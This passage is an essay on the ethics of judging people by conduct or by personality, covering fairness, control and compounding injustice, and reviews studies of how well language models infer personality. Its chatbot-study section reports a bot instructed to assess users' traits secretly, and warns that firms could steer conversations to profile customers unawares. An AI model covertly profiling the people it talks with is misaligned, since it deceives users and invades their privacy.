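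The argument applies equally to predictions from conduct. If a judge adds the third year because the burglar has four earlier convictions and such men usually reoffend, the judge is still punishing him for what he is predicted to do. A judge might instead add the year for a different reason, that a repeated crime deserves more punishment. Negative retributivism has no direct bearing on insurance or hiring, because a premium or a rejection letter is not a punishment.

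Ravid (2026) argues in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law* that these tools, taken together, are changing the person before the law from an autonomous individual into "merely a predicted object". They now influence both ends of the American criminal process, from where police patrol to which prisoners qualify for compassionate release. Ravid's main remedy, unlike Sabera's, is to let people answer back through due process, a right to contest AI and the right to speak in criminal proceedings.

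This remedy suits conduct better than personality. If a risk score counts a missed court date, the defendant can show that he was in hospital that day, or that the entry belongs to another man with the same name. Showing that he isn't callous is much harder, since he may look cold if he denies it calmly and manipulative if he weeps. Even with conduct, he can usually contest only the entry. The number of points added for a missed court date comes from what other defendants did, and he has no special knowledge of them.

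### Can a belief wrong someone?

The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief about a person can wrong them even if nobody acts on it. For example, a waiter might conclude from statistics about tipping that a black customer will leave a poor tip, serve him perfectly well, and then receive a poor tip. On Basu's view, the waiter may still have wronged the customer by what he believed. People care about how others think of them as well as how others treat them. Jorgensen lists Basu among the philosophers who hold that seeing someone as predictable in this way means seeing them as a thing pushed about by outside forces.

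If Basu is right, judgments of personality are especially risky, because they often demean people in a way that forecasts of particular acts do not. Most people would rather hear that they will probably miss a payment than that they are irresponsible. Such a judgment would wrong someone even if nobody acted on it, for example when a person asks a chatbot about a new neighbour out of curiosity and believes the answer.

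The main reply is that beliefs should follow the evidence. If the evidence shows that the neighbour is dishonest, a moral duty not to believe it would be a duty to be irrational, and few people can drop a belief at will. According to this reply, the wrong always lies in something connected to the belief rather than the belief itself, such as careless reasoning, a refusal to look further, contempt, or worse service. Basu's defenders can answer that people apologise for their thoughts, for example by saying "I'm sorry I thought you'd taken it." But people who say this may be apologising for jumping to a conclusion.

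The dispute makes little practical difference for most personality inferences. Both sides can criticise someone who decides from a neighbour's face that he is dishonest, because that is bad reasoning. They disagree only about unflattering beliefs that the evidence supports. The reply seems stronger in those cases, since someone who has been lied to five times by the same person surely does no wrong by believing that person is a liar.

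### Is there a right to be treated as an individual?

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, doubts that the demand to treat people as individuals has much substance. If it means that nobody may judge a person by the groups they belong to, it is absurd. In Beeghly's example, a lost five-year-old asks a stranger for help because he is wearing what looks like a shop uniform. She judges him purely as a member of a group but does nothing wrong.

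Lippert-Rasmussen's own definition, which Beeghly quotes from a 2011 article, avoids the absurdity. He defines treating someone as an individual as taking into account all relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. But this does not support a ban on personality scores, because by this definition an employer who ignored an accurate score on file would be failing to treat the applicant as an individual.

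Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think that failing to treat someone as an individual is wrong in itself. He thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. Beeghly gives an example that shows why his definition of treating someone as an individual doesn't by itself explain why failing to do so would be wrong. Someone who picks a cup from her cupboard without using everything she knows about it has failed to treat the cup as an individual, and nobody minds. If the same failure matters with people, it must be because of something else about them, such as the respect they are owed. Jorgensen reports Lippert-Rasmussen's point that treating people more individually can also leave them worse off, and that it conflicts with the principle that laws should be general. For example, an insurer that prices every driver separately treats them all more individually, but the drivers it thinks are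 dangerous will pay more than they did when everyone shared the cost.

These points defeat the slogan, but they are less effective against Eidelson, who argues that individuality matters because of autonomy. Jorgensen responds by redefining the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits, so one man's crimes are no reason to impose extra burdens on another who resembles him. She would allow predictions in principle, if they use factors that people know about and can control.

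### Past conduct is a prediction too

Jorgensen also points out that a risk score based on a man's convictions still depends on how other people behaved. This is a problem for anyone who objects only to the use of personality. A man with a long record who has firmly decided to stop offending has the same grievance as a careful man whom a test has marked as impulsive, because other people's behaviour counts against both.

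Dworkin's objection and Underwood's point about the lost chance to prove a forecast wrong both rule out detaining either man. Pundik's argument isn't specific to personality either, since using previous convictions as evidence of guilt worries him as much as using other predictive facts. Anyone who rejects personality scores on these grounds must also give up forecasts from criminal records, which would leave a parole board with very little basis for its decisions.

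Both Duff and Eidelson can treat one man differently from the other. Duff lets the convictions count because they are for crimes, but only until the man has served his punishment. Eidelson lets them count because they reflect his choices, and would insist that the board also look at what he has chosen since. Neither has to claim that it is always illegitimate to base a decision on personality. Duff leaves employers free to ask for assurances, and Eidelson wants people to make some judgments of character and to make them well.

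In one respect, a personality score can leave a person more freedom than a criminal record does, because the score can change if the person does. Jorgensen notes that older risk tools relied on facts that never change, such as age at first arrest, and that newer ones added facts that can, such as employment and current drug use. A man who has grown less impulsive could retake a personality test and get a different result, but his age at first arrest will stay the same however he lives.

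## Is it fair to count what people cannot control?

A man whom the police first arrested at sixteen might have avoided the arrest, but he never had the same chance to avoid being impulsive. Someone who accepts forecasting in general may therefore count the arrest against him and still refuse to count the impulsiveness. The argument for doing so runs:

1. It is fair to burden people only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid the burden by choosing well.
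2. People can choose their conduct.
3. For the most part, people cannot choose their personality.
4. It can therefore be fair to burden people because of their conduct, but it is usually unfair to burden them because of their personality.

The argument applies only to burdens, so a prison that offers its most impulsive inmates extra help with their tempers doesn't need to show that they could have avoided being impulsive.

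### Hart's "choosing system"

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed the idea of fair opportunity to explain why criminal law accepts excuses. Courts generally do not punish people who broke the law while unconscious, by mistake or under serious threats. Jeremy Bentham had thought that punishing them would cause suffering for nothing, because the threat of punishment could not have stopped them. Hart replied that punishing them might still deter other people, some of whom now risk breaking the law because they hope to plead an excuse. If deterrence were all that mattered, the law might work better without excuses.

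Hart's *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* compares excuses to the rules that cancel a will or a contract made by mistake or under a threat. Wills and contracts exist to carry out people's choices, so they have no force when there was no real choice. Criminal law with excuses is likewise a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what punishment an act will bring and then decide whether to do it. Without excuses, anyone could go to prison for accidentally bumping into a stranger, and nobody could plan their life to avoid such punishment.

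Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, quotes a later essay in which Hart says that the people we punish must have had the normal capacities to obey the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". Gardner links this requirement to the rule of law, the ideal that the law should give people fair warning.

Hart was writing about punishment for past acts, and his test doesn't require anyone to have chosen their temperament. An impulsive man has a fair opportunity to avoid punishment if he can stop himself from hitting people, and if he does, he stays out of prison. But if the state detained people for scoring high on impulsiveness, not hitting anyone would no longer keep him free. This is the best argument for treating conduct and personality differently, and it holds even if his temper is entirely his own fault.

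An impulsive man does have to try harder than a placid one to obey the law. Alex Voorhoeve argues in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* that the value of people's opportunities depends partly on how well their dispositions to choose equip them to get the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones. On that view, a law that looks only at conduct still gives the impulsive man a worse opportunity to stay free than it gives his placid neighbour, but a personality test would give him none.

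### Jorgensen's conditions

Jorgensen turns fair opportunity into conditions for using predictions in criminal law. These conditions require every predictor to be under people's deliberate control, and law-abiding people must have a real chance of avoiding it. Living in a dangerous neighbourhood would not qualify if a family could leave only in principle. People must also be able to find out which facts count and roughly how, so that they can avoid them on purpose and criticise the choice of facts. If a predictor still imposes an extra burden that people can't avoid, its benefits to those same people must outweigh the burden. A lower crime rate across a city would not compensate a harmless man whom the police stop every week.

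She applies the same idea to cash bail, the money defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial. The typical amount is $10,000, while people who stay in jail because they cannot pay have a median income of about $15,000 a year. Even if a judge tailored every decision to the individual, cash bail would still do the most harm to the poor.

A personality score fails the control condition unless people can change the trait. It may also fail the transparency condition if the program behind it learned its own predictors from a large database. Suppose the program finds that people who switch phone companies are arrested more often. Nobody who switched could have known this would count against them. Jorgensen says such methods tend towards retroactive law, because they give criminal significance to things that seemed harmless at the time.

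These conditions rule out most predictions about street crime, such as burglary, car theft and mugging. The best predictors of these crimes include unemployment, low income, little schooling and insecure housing, which Jorgensen regards as measures of disadvantage. Using them would further burden people who have already had less than their fair share. She also thinks that preventing any one of these offences usually does limited good, since most are either hard to predict or cause losses that money can make up for, whereas a false alarm can seriously harm an innocent person. She doubts that forecasts made without the forbidden predictors would be accurate enough to justify their use.

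She is more willing to allow prediction against fraud, wage theft and other white-collar crime. One offender can harm many victims, so preventing a single offence does more good. The people who come under suspicion are mostly well off, and extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them. She even thinks the case against secret predictors is much weaker for these crimes.

This is a reasonable comparison of harms, but it has little to do with control. If a secret program marks a bank clerk as a likely fraudster, he can no more avoid the mark than a poor man can avoid his postcode. The clerk's treatment is easier to defend because he loses less. It would be much harder to defend if the bank sacked him instead of checking his accounts. Jorgensen also says that white-collar crime tends to be more predictable than street crime, but she cites no supporting study.

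### Can people change their personalities?

People often cite genes to support the premise that we cannot control our personalities. *Heritability of Personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015) combined the results of many family, twin and adoption studies and put heritability at about 40%, meaning that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in personality among the people studied. This does not mean that 40% of any one person's character is fixed. Even a highly heritable trait can be correctable, as short sight is with glasses. The other 60% is not necessarily under people's control either, since it includes the effects of upbringing, luck and measurement error.

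Conduct is also partly heritable, so heritability is not a reason to treat personality differently. Rhee and Waldman (2002), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Antisocial Behavior*, combined 51 twin and adoption studies and attributed about 41% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genes. If heritability makes it unfair to count someone's impulsiveness, the same concern applies to counting the assaults they commit.

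Evidence on whether personality changes is more relevant. *Patterns of Mean-Level Change in Personality Traits Across the Life Course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) reviewed studies that followed people over time and found that on average people become more conscientious and emotionally stable as they age, especially between twenty and forty. But they don't change by deciding to on a particular day. Changing may not help them in a competition either, because someone who matures at the same rate as everyone else will still rank below the same people.

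Treatment can speed up personality change. Roberts, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention*, reviewed 207 studies, mostly of therapy, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. That would move someone from the middle of the range to above roughly 64% of people. Most of the improvement was in emotional stability. Conscientiousness, the trait that interests employers most, changed less.

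Some people change their personality traits without a therapist. Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2019), in *You Have to Follow Through*, gave students weekly challenges designed to shift traits they wanted to change, such as talking to a stranger to become more extraverted. Students who completed more challenges changed more, but wanting to change and accepting the challenges were not enough without completing them.

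The premise that people cannot control their personalities is too strong. They can change them, but only slowly and in part, and often with help that costs money. A man who can decide tonight not to hit anyone still can't become a placid person by tomorrow's bail hearing. The premise is most convincing when the decision will be made soon and the trait is hard to change, and less convincing when an insurer offers drivers a new test every two years and pays for a course that helps.

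### How much choice is behind a record?

An arrest record reflects where the police were as well as what a person did. Dancy (2024), in *Algorithms that predict crime are watching*, imagines a program called CrimeBuster that sends patrols to poor areas because arrest rates there are high. The rates may be high only because police already spend more time there. Two men might carry the same drugs on the same evening, and police search only the one on the heavily patrolled street. His record then depends partly on his choice to carry drugs and partly on police decisions he couldn't control.

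Jorgensen notes that some of the accuracy of risk tools is just an ability to predict arrests. She would not let previous contact with the police, income or postcode count against someone. A conviction is better evidence of conduct because a court has found that the person committed an offence, but convictions also depend on whom the police bring to court.

Even an accurate record may reflect choices made among poor options. Hart considers a Marxist objection to his theory, that legal excuses are of no use to people whose poverty leaves them no real alternative to crime. He grants that they may be useless to a man forced to steal by starvation, and says that the law might need to recognise extreme economic need as another excuse. Jorgensen similarly argues that children who grow up in concentrated urban poverty have far worse prospects of avoiding crime than other children.

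Old records raise a further problem. A man who stole a bicycle at eighteen had an opportunity not to, but at forty he cannot remove the theft from his past. Hart's argument requires only the earlier opportunity, provided that the man could have known the consequences of the theft. He could have known that it might lead to a fine, but hardly that twenty-two years later a program would use it to estimate whether he would stay in a sales job.

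The difference between conduct and personality is therefore real but smaller than the argument suggests. It is largest when someone who had decent alternatives and knew the consequences acted recently, and a court or some other fair procedure has established what they did. It almost disappears for an old arrest in a heavily policed area.

### When the score is right because of a wrong

A woman whose parents neglected her may grow up impulsive, and an insurer may correctly identify this from a test. If the insurer then charges her more, its assessment of her is accurate, but she pays a higher premium because of how her parents treated her.

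Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this compounding injustice. She distinguishes it from the better-known problem of inaccurate data. *Past injustice and future harm*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk she gave in 2020, uses COMPAS's false alarms about Black defendants as an example of injustice caused by inaccuracy. But in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2023), Hellman points out that past injustice also produces real differences between people in skills, health and wealth. Decisions based on accurate data about those differences can compound the injustice, and more accurate data will not help. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), the objection is to treating a wrong that someone has suffered, or its effects, as a reason to leave them even worse off.

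Several tools openly count things people cannot control. According to Dancy, COMPAS takes account of childhood abuse, and OASys, which English judges see before sentencing, takes account of whether the offender has been a victim of domestic violence. The Opioid Risk Tool, a short survey that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe strong painkillers, includes a question for female patients about sexual abuse before adolescence. A designer could delete those questions, but a measure of temperament might still indirectly reflect part of the same history.

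Hellman's argument applies to conduct as well as personality. If poverty that the state unjustly allowed pushed a man into burglary, counting the burglary against him also uses the effects of a wrong he suffered. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) objects that the argument proves too much. It compares two programs that send police to minority neighbourhoods, one using tainted crime records and the other using video. Unjust social conditions underlie the crime rates in both cases, so Hellman's argument would condemn both programs, although the second seems much easier to defend.

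This shows that compounding an injustice is not enough to rule a decision out. It can still be a reason against the decision, though other reasons may outweigh it. Catching a burglar protects his next victim, who may be as poor as he is, while charging a neglected woman more for insurance mostly saves other drivers a little money. One could also drop the question of who was wronged. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Eidelson's *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) is concerned with how severely unequal the pattern of opportunities is, whether or not it began with an injustice. On that approach, nobody would have to prove that the woman's parents neglected her.

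In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (2026), Tatiana Dancy, a legal philosopher in Melbourne, argues that inequality is only part of the problem. She thinks people have reasons to want punishment to depend on how they behave when they know their options and have the resources to pursue them. Some of these reasons are instrumental, since people can avoid punishment that depends on their choices. Others are not. For example, people may want their lives to reflect their own decisions even if somebody else would decide better. A tool that adds the same number of points for parental neglect whatever the defendant's race could treat every group equally and still ignore both kinds of reason.

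In her 2024 article, Dancy concludes that courts should give harsher penalties only for bad behaviour, never for "other physical, mental or social characteristics". That would exclude personality from sentencing. But she later describes a kind of choice that people do not have if they lack the knowledge or resources to act differently, which also limits the use of conduct.

### Gaming the score

A weakness of controllable predictors is that people can change them without changing anything that matters. Jorgensen argues that such gaming is a problem only when four conditions hold: the predictor is loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about, people can alter it, altering it is easy, and doing so leaves what the decision-maker cares about unchanged. The admission test for American law schools does not meet all four, because applicants who practise reasoning to raise their scores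 also become better at reasoning. Similarly, a defendant who attends every hearing to improve his risk score has done what the court wanted.

Personality questionnaires often meet all four. One COMPAS question asks defendants whether they can "sweet talk" people into getting what they want. A manipulative man who knows how the answer counts will say no and remain just as manipulative. The questionnaire therefore penalises honest respondents for a trait they can barely control, while those who lie avoid the penalty.

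A court could keep the scoring secret, or infer the trait from something defendants don't know it is examining, such as how they speak. Either would make cheating harder only by removing the control and transparency that were supposed to make the prediction fair. Judging people by conduct avoids this dilemma more often, because paying debts is the easiest way to look like someone who pays them.

But a person's control over a predictor can also be a reason to leave it out. If courts counted friends' arrests, a man could lower his score by abandoning his friends. For this reason, Underwood, whom Jorgensen quotes, warned against using even controllable facts about behaviour that people generally regard as private.

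### What do people think is fair?

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans about a program that helps judges in Broward County, Florida, decide whom to release on bail. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, on a seven-point scale, with an example question for each kind. Of the respondents, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 380 came from a sample that roughly matched the national population. The table gives the Mechanical Turk group's results, leaving out neutral answers.

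| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
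| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The Mechanical Turk workers were more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole, but the other sample ranked the items similarly.

Nearly everyone accepted the use of a defendant's own criminal record, but people split almost evenly on personality. Whether a factor was conduct did not fully explain their answers, since behaviour at school was the least accepted factor of all. The most accepted was current charges, even though a charge is only an accusation.

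Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked people to rate each item on eight properties, including relevance, reliability and whether a person can change it by making a choice. The odds that someone would call an item fair rose 2.47-fold with each extra point for relevance, but only 1.18-fold with each extra point for choice. Control therefore seemed to matter, but much less than relevance. The wording may have understated the importance of control, because people cannot change a past crime even if they could have chosen not to commit it. People may also call an item relevant because they already think it fair.

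Respondents mostly agreed about how an item's properties affect whether it is fair to use. A single statistical model, given each respondent's own ratings of those properties, correctly predicted about 88% of their fairness judgments. They disagreed more about the facts, especially about causes. Two people who disagree about using personality in bail decisions may therefore share principles but differ over whether personality causes people to break bail.

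Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a British city about invented cases in which a computer had turned someone down for a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, frozen a bank account or moved a passenger off a full flight. Several participants asked whether the person could have done anything differently. One objected that "you don't choose your gender", and another thought that a driver who had caused many accidents deserved to pay more. One participant accepted a bank's refusal of a loan because the bank had told the applicant what would have changed the decision, such as asking for less money. Another worried that people would use such information to game the system. The interviews show how people reason about control, but the sample was too small and too young to show how common that reasoning is.

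Barbara Kiviat found similar reasoning among American lawmakers, who wanted insurers to make exceptions for customers whose credit had suffered through events such as illness or divorce. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports that people's politics, and whether they had personal experience of bail decisions, affected which information they thought a bail program could fairly use. Almost all the research comes from Western democracies, according to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the field, so people elsewhere may draw the line between choice and circumstance differently.

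## How well can AI read personality?

The Americans who rated information for bail decisions cared more about whether it was relevant than about whether defendants could have chosen otherwise. A personality score must be accurate to be relevant. A judge can learn about a defendant's impulsiveness from a score only if impulsive people get higher scores than others. Researchers have been testing programs that infer personality traits since about 2005. They started with essays, later used Facebook activity and photographs, and have tested language models since 2023.

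### The standard test

In nearly all the studies, researchers collect people's answers to a personality questionnaire along with other data from them, such as posts or a recorded interview. A program estimates each person's traits from the other data alone, and the researchers correlate its estimates with the questionnaire scores.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) used data from 1,000 adults who had taken a 100-item personality test through a Facebook app and donated their profiles to research. The researchers gave each person's last 200 status updates, in batches of 20, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. They asked the models to rate the person from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits, repeated the request three times and averaged the ratings. The test was "zero-shot", meaning the models were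 given no examples of posts with the correct scores attached. On average, their ratings had a correlation of 0.29 with the personality test scores.

The older method is to train a program on people whose personality scores the researchers already know. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used interviews in which 1,408 people aged 55 to 64 told their life stories in four chapters, along with each person's answers to a 240-item questionnaire. The researchers split the group into five parts, trained the program on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been tested. Testing on new people matters because a program can memorise coincidences among the people it was trained on. If one very conscientious participant talked about canoeing, the program might learn that canoeists are conscientious.

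A correlation of 0.29 is easier to picture as a bet. When two measures are normally distributed, meaning that they follow the usual bell curve, someone above the median on one is above the median on the other with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

At *r* = 0.29, the model and the questionnaire would place about 59% of people on the same side of the middle on a given trait. Of 100 people the model rated above the middle, roughly 41 would fall below it on the questionnaire.

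### What a questionnaire score establishes

These studies judge AI's accuracy against questionnaires, which only record how people describe themselves. People rate how well each statement in a list fits them, and the ratings are added up. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) lists some familiar weaknesses of this method: people like to look good, they get tired of answering, and the questions cannot capture how their behaviour varies with the setting.

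The scores are still informative. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reports that when people retake the same Big Five questionnaire after a few weeks, their new scores correlate with their first ones at between 0.67 and 0.85. Two different questionnaires for the same trait usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9, and the scores are related to many outcomes in later life. A high conscientiousness score therefore establishes that someone describes herself as more conscientious than most people do, and that she will probably continue to, but it doesn't establish that she has finished jobs on time.

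Peters and Matz also had friends' ratings for 68 of the Facebook users. These correlated with the users' own scores at 0.30, about as well as the models' ratings did. On conscientiousness, the models' and friends' ratings matched each other more closely than either matched the users' own. Perhaps both captured something that the users missed in themselves, or perhaps both reflected the same public image. A sample of 68 is too small to tell which, and nobody checked how the users actually behaved.

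Even a program that matched the questionnaire perfectly would reveal only what the person would have answered if asked. Asking is easy, so the main attraction of inferring the answer is that it works on people who have not been asked, have refused to answer, or might lie.

Correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores, so a program can rank people fairly well and still be wrong about nearly all of them. Both GPT models rated the Facebook users as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the users rated themselves. A rating of "2 out of 5 for conscientiousness" may therefore reflect the model's tendency to give low scores more than the person's carelessness.

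### Facebook Likes and the doubts that followed

The field became famous in 2013, when Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the pages that some 58,000 volunteers had "liked" on Facebook to predict their personality traits, along with private facts such as their politics and sexual orientation. For openness, the prediction was nearly as accurate as having people retake a personality questionnaire. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a similar program's estimates with those of volunteers' friends, who filled in a short questionnaire. The program's estimates correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the friends' at 0.49. Many newspapers reported that computers now knew people better than their friends did.

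The result about friends depends on using self-descriptions as the measure of accuracy. Novikov and colleagues raised broader doubts in their 2021 review of 220 more recent papers. Only a fifth of the papers reported using separate data to train, adjust and test a program. Among those, the highest believable correlations with questionnaires were between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait. Two questionnaires for the same trait usually correlate much more strongly, at 0.6 to 0.9, so Novikov and colleagues concluded that an inferred score cannot simply replace a measured one.

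They also asked whether inferred traits behave like traits, and the little evidence they found was discouraging. The inferred scores for the five traits were less stable over time and overlapped more, as if the programs were measuring fewer than five things. Programs trained on one kind of text did much worse on another, though still better than guessing. The last weakness matters most in practice because an employer who buys a program trained on Facebook posts will probably use it on cover letters.

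### What language models can do

A language model needs no special training data to attempt a personality reading, so anybody can now ask for one of anybody else. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison of recent models, tested 20 of them on twelve tasks from the behavioural sciences. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did best overall. Two of the tasks involve estimating personality, but neither includes anything the person wrote or did. In one, the model predicts a Big Five score from facts such as age, race and gender. In the other, it predicts one of a person's five scores from the other four.

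Predicting conscientiousness from race and gender is stereotyping, and doing it well would show only that a model knows the group averages. Huang and colleagues grade individual predictions by their average error, which a model can keep fairly low by guessing near the middle for everyone. They found that general-purpose models predict the average well but tend to underestimate how much people differ. Someone assessing one applicant needs a model that can tell how that applicant differs from the average.

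Models do better when they have people's own words, but how much better depends on what the people were talking about. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange messages with a GPT-4 chatbot, fifteen messages each, before filling in a questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and later had GPT-4 score the transcripts:

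| The chatbot's instructions | Average correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Rate the user's Big Five traits without letting them notice | 0.44 |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 |

The same model did the scoring each time, so the differences come from the conversations. A more capable model might learn more from an ordinary request for help with a spreadsheet, but such a request may reveal little about personality. People in the experiment found the chatbot that was secretly assessing them just as natural and pleasant as the one that was only getting to know them. A company could get better readings by steering the conversation, and its customers might never know.

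Facebook posts gave weaker results in an Italian study. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o two years of posts from 1,214 users, most of them women under 26. Even after the researchers combined both models' ratings across both years, the correlations with the users' own questionnaire scores ranged only from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. The correlations were low partly because the questionnaire had only two questions per trait. Correcting for its unreliability raises the range to between 0.18 and 0.31.

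The two models agreed with each other much more than with the users. Their ratings of extraversion correlated with each other at 0.83. Marengo and colleagues take this as evidence that both models pick up real signals of personality. But the models would also be likely to agree if both had learned the same stereotypes from similar training text, such as that people who post a lot of party photos are outgoing. So if two chatbots give someone the same answer about a new colleague, the second answer is much weaker confirmation than it seems.

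Asking the same chatbot again doesn't help either. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, gave four models interviews with 518 American adults about their lives and how they coped with stress. When they ran one of the models three times on the same transcripts, its trait ratings barely changed. But no model's ratings reached a correlation of 0.30 with any of the Big Five scores. Models also seem to be bad at assessing their own reliability. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, asked ChatGPT 4 how confident it was in each estimate, and found that it had trouble identifying texts that were too thin or unrepresentative to support one.

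### Why the best and worst results differ so much

The same interviews later produced some of the highest correlations in the field. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) first prompted GPT-5 mini in the ordinary way, and its best correlation was 0.16. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, continuing its training on four-fifths of the interviews with the questionnaire scores attached. On the remaining fifth, its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at up to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness.

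If that held up elsewhere, it would far exceed the ceiling in the 2021 review. But the test group contained only about 104 people, and the researchers divided the sample only once. When they repeated the training with identical settings, the correlation for extraversion fell from 0.39 to 0.17. The correlation for openness was slightly negative both times.

The sample is a bigger worry. It combined five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and members of the public, and each study asked its own questions. A model can easily distinguish a firefighter's interview from a patient's. If the groups differed in how conscientious they said they were, a model could score well by recognising the group and giving everyone in it roughly the group's average. Zhu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry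 over to any single population. They don't report testing whether group differences explain the scores, but another of their findings would fit that explanation. A simpler method they tried on the same interviews did no better when trained on 414 people than on 82. That is surprising if it was learning subtle signs of character, though they suggest its fixed settings may be the reason.

Custom training generally seems to help. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, which used a large sample of written answers, also found that zero-shot models did worst. But custom training also fits a program more closely to the people and questions it learned from.

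The most favourable zero-shot results come from a small study of just over 160 people. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) recorded people either saying whatever came into their heads or keeping short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models scored the transcripts. The average of their scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as ratings by friends and family usually do, or better, and also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. In *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan announced that AI could judge personality as accurately as "those closest to you", or more so. Further down, the university acknowledged that the study did not directly compare the models with friends or family.

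*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the same participants, so its results are not independent support. For about two weeks, 108 people spent a minute a day describing the day's most significant event, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Six models then rated the participants for problems such as anxiety, hostility and lack of restraint. The ratings correlated with the participants' own reports at 0.42 on average, and at 0.28 for changes from one day to the next.

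The diaries probably worked better than the interviews because people described their own feelings and behaviour on many separate days. Averaging over occasions helps here for the same reason it helped with Newcomb's boys at summer camp. The diaries also gave the models a good deal of conduct to go on. If a man describes losing his temper on six days out of fourteen, it takes little insight to rate him as hot-tempered, and a decision-maker could use the six outbursts directly. But a court or an insurer will seldom have two weeks of candid diaries. It is more likely to have a form, a few emails or a recorded call, which are closer to the material that gave correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

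### Does it work equally well for everyone?

Peters and Matz found gender differences in GPT models' personality ratings that did not match questionnaire scores and that a correlation would have hidden. On the questionnaire, women scored somewhat higher than men for agreeableness and neuroticism. The models rated women higher for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and about the same as men for neuroticism. The models' errors were larger for men on several traits, but they ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women.

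An employer who hired everyone above a fixed score for conscientiousness would therefore turn away more men than their own answers would justify, even though a check of the correlations would show nothing wrong. Separate pass marks for each sex would remove this gap, but would mean treating applicants differently because of their sex.

In the chatbot experiment, Peters and colleagues compared people by age, gender, race, education and income and found few significant differences in accuracy. They rightly call this preliminary, because to get large enough groups they had to combine data from all three chatbots and put everyone who wasn't white into one category. Such a comparison could miss an error that affected only Black or only Asian American users. Wright's study did not test for differences by age, gender or race. Testing for these differences is especially important with text, because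 a model may treat a dialect as a sign of character.

### Faces

Programs that infer personality from faces often start from features people didn't choose, whereas writing is at least something a person does. The evidence for these programs is also weaker and harder to interpret than the evidence for programs that analyze writing.

Early work used profile pictures. *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality* (2017) paired 11,736 of them with their owners' questionnaire scores. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) describes two similar projects. In one, which covered more than 66,000 Twitter users, features of the pictures correlated with conscientiousness at 0.19. But the researchers had estimated conscientiousness from the users' tweets, so they were comparing one inference with another. In the other, a program sorted people correctly about 60% of the time. The clues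 in both came mostly from the choice of picture, which is a trivial act, rather than from the shape of anyone's face. Agreeable and extraverted people tended to pick pictures with warm colours, and neurotic people tended to post indoor scenes or pictures without a face.

Claims about reading personality from the face itself have held up less well. Hartman and colleagues reported that people tend to see men with wide faces as less moral. *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies* (2024) tested whether people with wide faces describe themselves differently. One of its studies measured the faces of 1,692 Facebook users and compared the measurements with their answers to 100-item questionnaires. The ratio of facial width to height did not predict how people said they behave.

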